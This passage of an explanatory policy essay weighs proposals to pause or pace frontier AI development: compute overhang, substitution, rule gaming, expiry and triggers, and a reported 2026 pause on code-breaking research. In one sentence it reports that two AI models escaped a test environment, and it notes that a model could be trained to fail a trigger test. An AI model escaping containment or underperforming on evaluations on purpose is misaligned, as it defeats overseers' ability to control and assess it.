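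The work could also move within a country, to chips, labs or military projects that the rules don't cover. AI Futures is concerned about "dark compute", meaning chips that an international agreement doesn't monitor. A rule that covers only the five fastest labs, like the California bill, would leave the sixth free to hire frustrated researchers from those five. Bostrom warns that if a pause exempted national security, AI work might shift from civilian companies to the military, where the public would know less about it and the safety research might be worse.

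Moving AI development is harder than switching drugs, though. Someone who wants heroin can find a dealer the same day, but training a leading model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity. A new developer would need years to build that capacity and would struggle to hide it.

### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

While a rule stops companies from training larger models, chip makers can keep improving their chips and selling more of them. When the rule ends, companies could use all the accumulated computing power, called *compute overhang*, for training at once. AI might then improve in one leap, leaving safety researchers no time to study the stages in between and everyone else no time to adjust.

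The table shows an invented example in which the compute available for the largest training run triples every year.

| Compute used in the largest training run | No pause | Two-year pause, then no limit | Two-year pause, then a limit that triples every six months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2, as the pause ends | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| Year 4 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

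If the pause ends with no further limit, training compute rises ninefold at once. If the limit instead rises in steps, compute returns to its old path by year 4, and no step more than triples it. Compute still grows faster than before the pause, but each new generation arrives six months after the last.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a researcher searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for technologies that caught up quickly after something external had held them back while their main input kept improving. The search found no good examples.

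The closest example of an outside interruption followed by a leap is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry, and it didn't properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose sharply for two years, although it never quite returned to the old trend. Optical cables also had a pause followed by a leap, but that pause was technical, because the next design needed three changes to work at the same time.

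Nuclear power is another technology where few people expect an overhang. Its supporters hope that lighter regulation would bring construction costs back down to their 1960s level, about a tenth of today's. If the 1960s trend of falling costs had continued in the background, as people who expect an overhang assume for AI, lighter regulation should cut costs to about a millionth of today's.

AI Impacts suggests some reasons why overhang is rare. Temporary bans seldom end completely. Investors and talented people leave a field that a government has shut down. If the restricted industry was a major buyer of an input, that input also improves more slowly.

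This evidence is useful, but I would not rely on it heavily for AI. Few technologies have had the kind of pause that could produce an overhang, and the nearest match did show a jump. The reasons also apply less well to the pacing proposals than to a complete ban. Under the AI Futures plan for a pause, companies would keep earning money from existing models, so they would have good reason to keep buying chips and could keep most of their staff. That would reduce the harm from delay but also preserve the overhang.

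So a jump is plausible after a long pause that ends suddenly, and much less likely after a short one or a gradual slowdown. AI Futures considers a jump a bigger problem for international agreements, because they could last for years and leave a lot of unused compute if they collapsed. Better algorithms could add to the jump, since researchers can still develop ideas during a pause, even if they can't test them on large models.

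### Does safety research need the newest models?

In September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, the AI researcher Nora Belrose published the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose argued that safety researchers need feedback from real systems, and that the years before large language models had been something like a pause, in which these researchers produced mostly abstract theory that proved of little use.

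No pause followed, so nobody tested the prediction. The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because researchers today have far more capable models to study and would still have them during a pause. Two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and a pause would give researchers more time to find out why models do such things.

Bostrom also argues that until superintelligence is nearly ready, researchers don't know which algorithms it will use, so they can study only its predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it in a restricted setting, raise its capabilities slowly to see how it fails, and have it help with the research. For this reason, a pause at that point is often best in his timing model.

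Safety research on today's models can still be useful even if research on later models is more valuable. Suppose a month of work on today's models is worth half as much as a month on the next generation. A one-year pause would then add the equivalent of six months of work on the next generation. But the pause could also shorten the time researchers have with those newer models. If overhang sped up development after the pause and cut that time from 12 months to six, the gain and the loss would cancel out. The learning lost by studying older models is therefore mainly a problem when development speeds up sharply after a pause.

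The comparison with medicine is imperfect. A company can try a new heart stent on a few hundred patients, and if the stent is bad, only those patients are harmed. An experiment on a dangerous enough AI system might harm people outside the laboratory. But AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which no doctor can do with a patient.

A pause could also prolong dangers that better AI would reduce. For example, existing models might help someone make a biological weapon, and a later model might help design a defence against it. This objection depends on whether later models would help defenders more than attackers, which nobody knows in advance.

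### Could companies game the rules or profit from them?

When a rule sets a target, people work towards it even if it no longer reflects the danger. Under the 55 mph speed limit, states that wanted to keep their federal money sent police to the interstates, which were already the safest roads.

For AI, the obvious thing to limit is compute, because an auditor can count chips. But compute measures danger less well as algorithms improve. In the earlier example, a company whose total compute tripled every year could undo a tenfold cut in its research compute in about two years. If better algorithms also halved the compute it needed each year, the cut would last only about 15 months. (Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under the rule, because researchers need compute to test them.)

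Direct estimates of risk would track the danger better, but they are easier to manipulate. AI Futures notes that a company could bribe officials to overlook forbidden training, but that this would be fairly easy to catch because the rule is clear-cut. It is much harder to prove that a risk estimate is biased.

Bostrom also warns of "safety theater", meaning paperwork that slows useful products without reducing serious risks. Staff who might have looked for dangerous behaviour would fill in forms instead. This is quite likely if lawmakers write detailed procedures for a technology that changes every few months.

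Some people suspect that large AI companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. Earlier cases give this some support. When the FDA relaxed its rules for certain medical devices, far more new companies entered those markets, which suggests that the old rules had protected established companies.

The effect of pacing would depend on which companies it covered. If it restricted only the leaders, smaller companies could catch up, but less careful developers might then build dangerous models. If it limited every company to using 5 percent of its compute to improve its models, a company with a million chips could use 50,000 for that work, and one with 20,000 chips could use 1,000. The larger company would keep its 50-to-1 advantage. Requiring companies to publish their safety research would help the smaller ones a little, since they could use the results for free.

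A campaign for pacing could unite the industry against safety. Bostrom suggests that leading companies might respond by playing down the risks and reducing the influence of their own safety researchers. This doesn't seem to have happened so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, but their support may weaken when a bill sets actual limits.

### Would a temporary pause ever end?

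Congress kept the national speed limit until 1995, although the oil embargo that prompted it ended in 1974. AI Impacts explains why temporary restrictions often outlast their original cause. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is about to expire, and it now has the advantage of defending the status quo. The industry opposing it has less money and influence than before.

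Bostrom adds a psychological reason why a delay might keep being extended. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may stand at the edge for a long time, because each moment seems like a bad one to jump. The people deciding when to launch superintelligence might likewise keep waiting a little longer. If they were neither old nor ill, waiting would also suit them better than it suited many other people.

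In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety guidelines. Some of the guidelines have since become looser, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt. AI Impacts treats this as an example of restrictions that never fully went away. It is also a fairly good model for AI pacing, because the halt was short and scientists used the time to decide which experiments were safe.

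Rules can also end too soon. St. Paul began to loosen its rent cap less than a year after voters approved it. Bostrom thinks that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Premature warnings could have a similar effect if no disaster follows. But the 2023 call for a pause failed and the feared catastrophe didn't happen, yet three years later more than a thousand AI employees signed a statement on pacing.

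The greater danger for a purely American rule seems to be early collapse. Companies would lobby against it, and each new Chinese model would strengthen their case. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay. A strict worldwide ban is more likely to become permanent, because no country would be developing advanced AI and showing the others its benefits. Such a ban would also need a powerful enforcement system, which Bostrom fears could push the world toward totalitarianism.

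### A secret pause in code-breaking research

In December 2026 journalists revealed that the US government had already asked AI companies to pause one narrow kind of research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption (VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

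VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. Geo News cites unnamed sources who say all three did, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, is considering further rules. It might require security clearances for sensitive work and insist on seeing important findings first.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and newer encryption standards don't have them. The companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They also defend the testing that found the weaknesses, because finding a flaw early gives defenders time to act.

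*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the best argument against the pause. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings but objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that people trust an encryption system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The security expert Christopher Soghoian makes the second point in Geo News, saying "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

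The pause reportedly set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese companies are 90 days behind and kept working, they could have closed about two-thirds of the gap in this field. The pause also came just when the companies might have helped check which systems were weak. In the 1990s, the US government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs and eventually failed.

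Even so, the case for the pause is stronger than the case for most of the earlier rules. The pause targets a specific danger, leaves nearly all other AI research alone, and gives defenders time to replace the weak encryption. Once the most important systems have switched, new discoveries about the old encryption will be much less dangerous, and the case for the pause will be much weaker.

Secrecy is harder to defend, because outsiders can't check whether a secret rule treats companies equally or still serves its purpose. VandeHei reports that the NSA also occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several without making clear why it keeps this heavier regulation secret.

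The episode does show that a government can get leading AI companies to stop a line of research just by asking. But pausing code-breaking research costs them little revenue, and they might resist a request to stop improving their main products.

### Designing a rule that is harder to defeat

An international agreement would do the most to prevent substitution. AI Futures estimates that pacing in the United States alone could gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. But without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to prove that it was complying. AI Futures therefore wants governments to develop better tools for checking compliance now, such as monitors on data-centre networks and modifications that let chips run finished models but not train new ones.

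Bostrom describes a more modest deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle. This would be easier to verify than a permanent limit. It might also be easier to agree on, because each side would give up only a few months of progress, the same as its rival.

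Triggers can stop a rule from starting too early or lasting too long. A government could tighten limits when models passed tests of AI research ability, and AI Futures would loosen the American limit if China accelerated. Lawmakers should set the triggers in advance, because companies and regulators will disagree about whether models have reached a milestone once money depends on the answer. They should use several tests, since a company can train a model to fail one.

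An expiry date helps keep a pause from becoming permanent, but it can make overhang worse. If everyone knows a pause will end on 1 January, companies will save up chips, data and ideas for that day. Raising the limit in steps, as in the right-hand column of the table above, would be better. Anyone who wants to extend the pause should also have to show what researchers learned during it. International agreements also need a safeguard in case they suddenly break down. AI Futures has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that neither side could use its stockpile to race ahead.

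Exemptions can reduce the harm from delay, especially in medicine. Drug developers should be free to use any existing model and to train specialised ones, such as models that predict protein shapes. The exemption should depend on what a model can do, because if a label were enough, AI companies would call their general models medical to qualify. Biological models would also need their own safety tests, because some could help design a pathogen. It is reasonable to exempt safety research on the condition that researchers publish it. A blanket exemption for the military would be a mistake, since it would allow the most dangerous work to continue with the least scrutiny.

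Regulators should measure the side effects of pacing as well as the pace itself. They would need regular estimates of how far behind Chinese models are, how much unused or unmonitored compute has built up, and what the safety research has discovered. Companies could start now by reporting how they divide their compute and what safety incidents they have had. If Chinese models closed half the gap within three months, or if a year of safety research produced nothing useful, officials would then know in time to change the rule.
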